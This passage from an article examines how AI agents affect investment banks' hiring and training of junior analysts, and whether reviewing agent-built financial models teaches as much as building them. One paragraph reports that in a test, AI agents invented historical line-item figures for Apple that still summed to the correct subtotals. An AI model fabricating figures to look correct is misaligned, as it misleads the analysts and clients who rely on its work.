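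Adams favours this view and cites PwC's study of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the US. The roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills, such as leadership, that employers used to expect from senior staff. Openings for these roles grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10%. But more than half of that period had passed by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the figures cover all industries. Adams also coaches people who want to work in investment banking, and that business depends on banks continuing to hire.

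Many banks tell recruits that there will be as many jobs as before and that the work will be better. A Goldman executive said new employees would manage a "virtual army" of AI from the moment they start (Hale, 2026, *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*). Someone has to check what the agents produce, and an analyst who spends less time building models could spend more with clients. Banks have an interest in this message because they still compete for the best graduates.

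Davies doubts that junior analysts will spend more time with clients, because client contact is limited and senior bankers are cautious about letting juniors speak in meetings until they have proved themselves. Davies expects analysts to do more reviewing instead, asking agents for corrections as their bosses once asked them in late-night "pls fix" emails.

The 2026 figures best fit no change in the number of analysts, but they come from a busy year. Banks have not yet had to decide how many analysts to keep when deals are scarce and agents are capable.

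### Learning to judge a model without building one

Analysts' repetitive work has also served as their training. Fortune reported in 2024 that roughly 40% of one class of Goldman partners had started as campus analysts. Suppose a bank hires 300 analysts a year and 15 of them eventually become managing directors. If it cuts the class to 100, it must promote 15% of them instead of 5% to produce the same number, or hire senior bankers from rivals. Hiring from rivals won't work if every bank has cut its class. Adams adds that a chief executive who makes the cut in 2027 gets the savings immediately and may have left by 2037, when the shortage appears.

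Even if classes stay the same size, analysts may get less practice. When forecast cash flow turned negative in 2027, an analyst used to trace the formulas from sheet to sheet to find the cause, such as unpaid customer bills growing faster than sales. Doing this many times teaches analysts how the parts of a model fit together. Felix now does the search and suggests the correction, so the analyst doesn't learn by tracing the formulas.

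It is unclear whether people learn as much by reviewing an agent's models as by building their own, and none of the banks and training firms discussed here has published a test. The case for reviewing is that an analyst could review ten models in the time it takes to build one, and so see a wider range of companies and mistakes. A trainer could also plant errors in a model and immediately tell the analyst which ones they missed, whereas an analyst who builds a model may never hear about its errors.

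But reviewers need to know what a sound model looks like, and agents' errors can be subtle. In Feldman's test, Shortcut and Claude invented past figures for individual lines of Apple's accounts that still added up to the correct subtotals. Many of the bankers in the BankerToolBench study, who had learned the job before agents existed, had not checked whether key values were formulas. Experience building models doesn't guarantee skill. In Panko's small experiment, experienced builders did not make significantly fewer errors than undergraduates.

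A bank with 60 new analysts could test this itself. Half of them, chosen at random, would build their first five models by hand, and the other half would review and repair an agent's versions. Three months later, all 60 would look for ten errors planted in an unfamiliar workbook and build a small model without help. If individual scores on the error test typically vary by about 20 percentage points, the bank could reliably detect a difference of about 15 points between the groups' averages. Several banks would have to pool their results to detect a smaller difference.

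Training has changed slowly so far. In Financial Edge's survey, the most consistent complaint was that AI training was too theoretical and did not show people how to use the tools on a live deal. Financial Edge recommends exercises based on real deal tasks, lessons on invented data and confidentiality, and an experienced AI user in each deal team. It also suggests that banks count the revisions each piece of work needs, which would help show whether the training works. Financial Edge sells training to banks, so it has a commercial interest in these recommendations.

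Others want to keep some of the old apprenticeship. Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, argues that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeship with AI (Crosman, 2026, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*). Feldman, of Wall Street Prep, advises people to try an agent first on a model they have already built or reviewed, so they have something to compare its work with. His company sells modelling courses, so it benefits if analysts keep learning to build models by hand.

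Feldman's advice depends on a new analyst having built some models. A bank could ensure this by having new analysts build their first few models without the agent. The experts in FrontierFinance took 18.3 hours per model. At that rate, five models would take about 90 hours. Some junior bankers work that much in a week, according to 华尔街见闻's profile of Rogo, so a bank would lose little by waiting, even if the practice helped only slightly.
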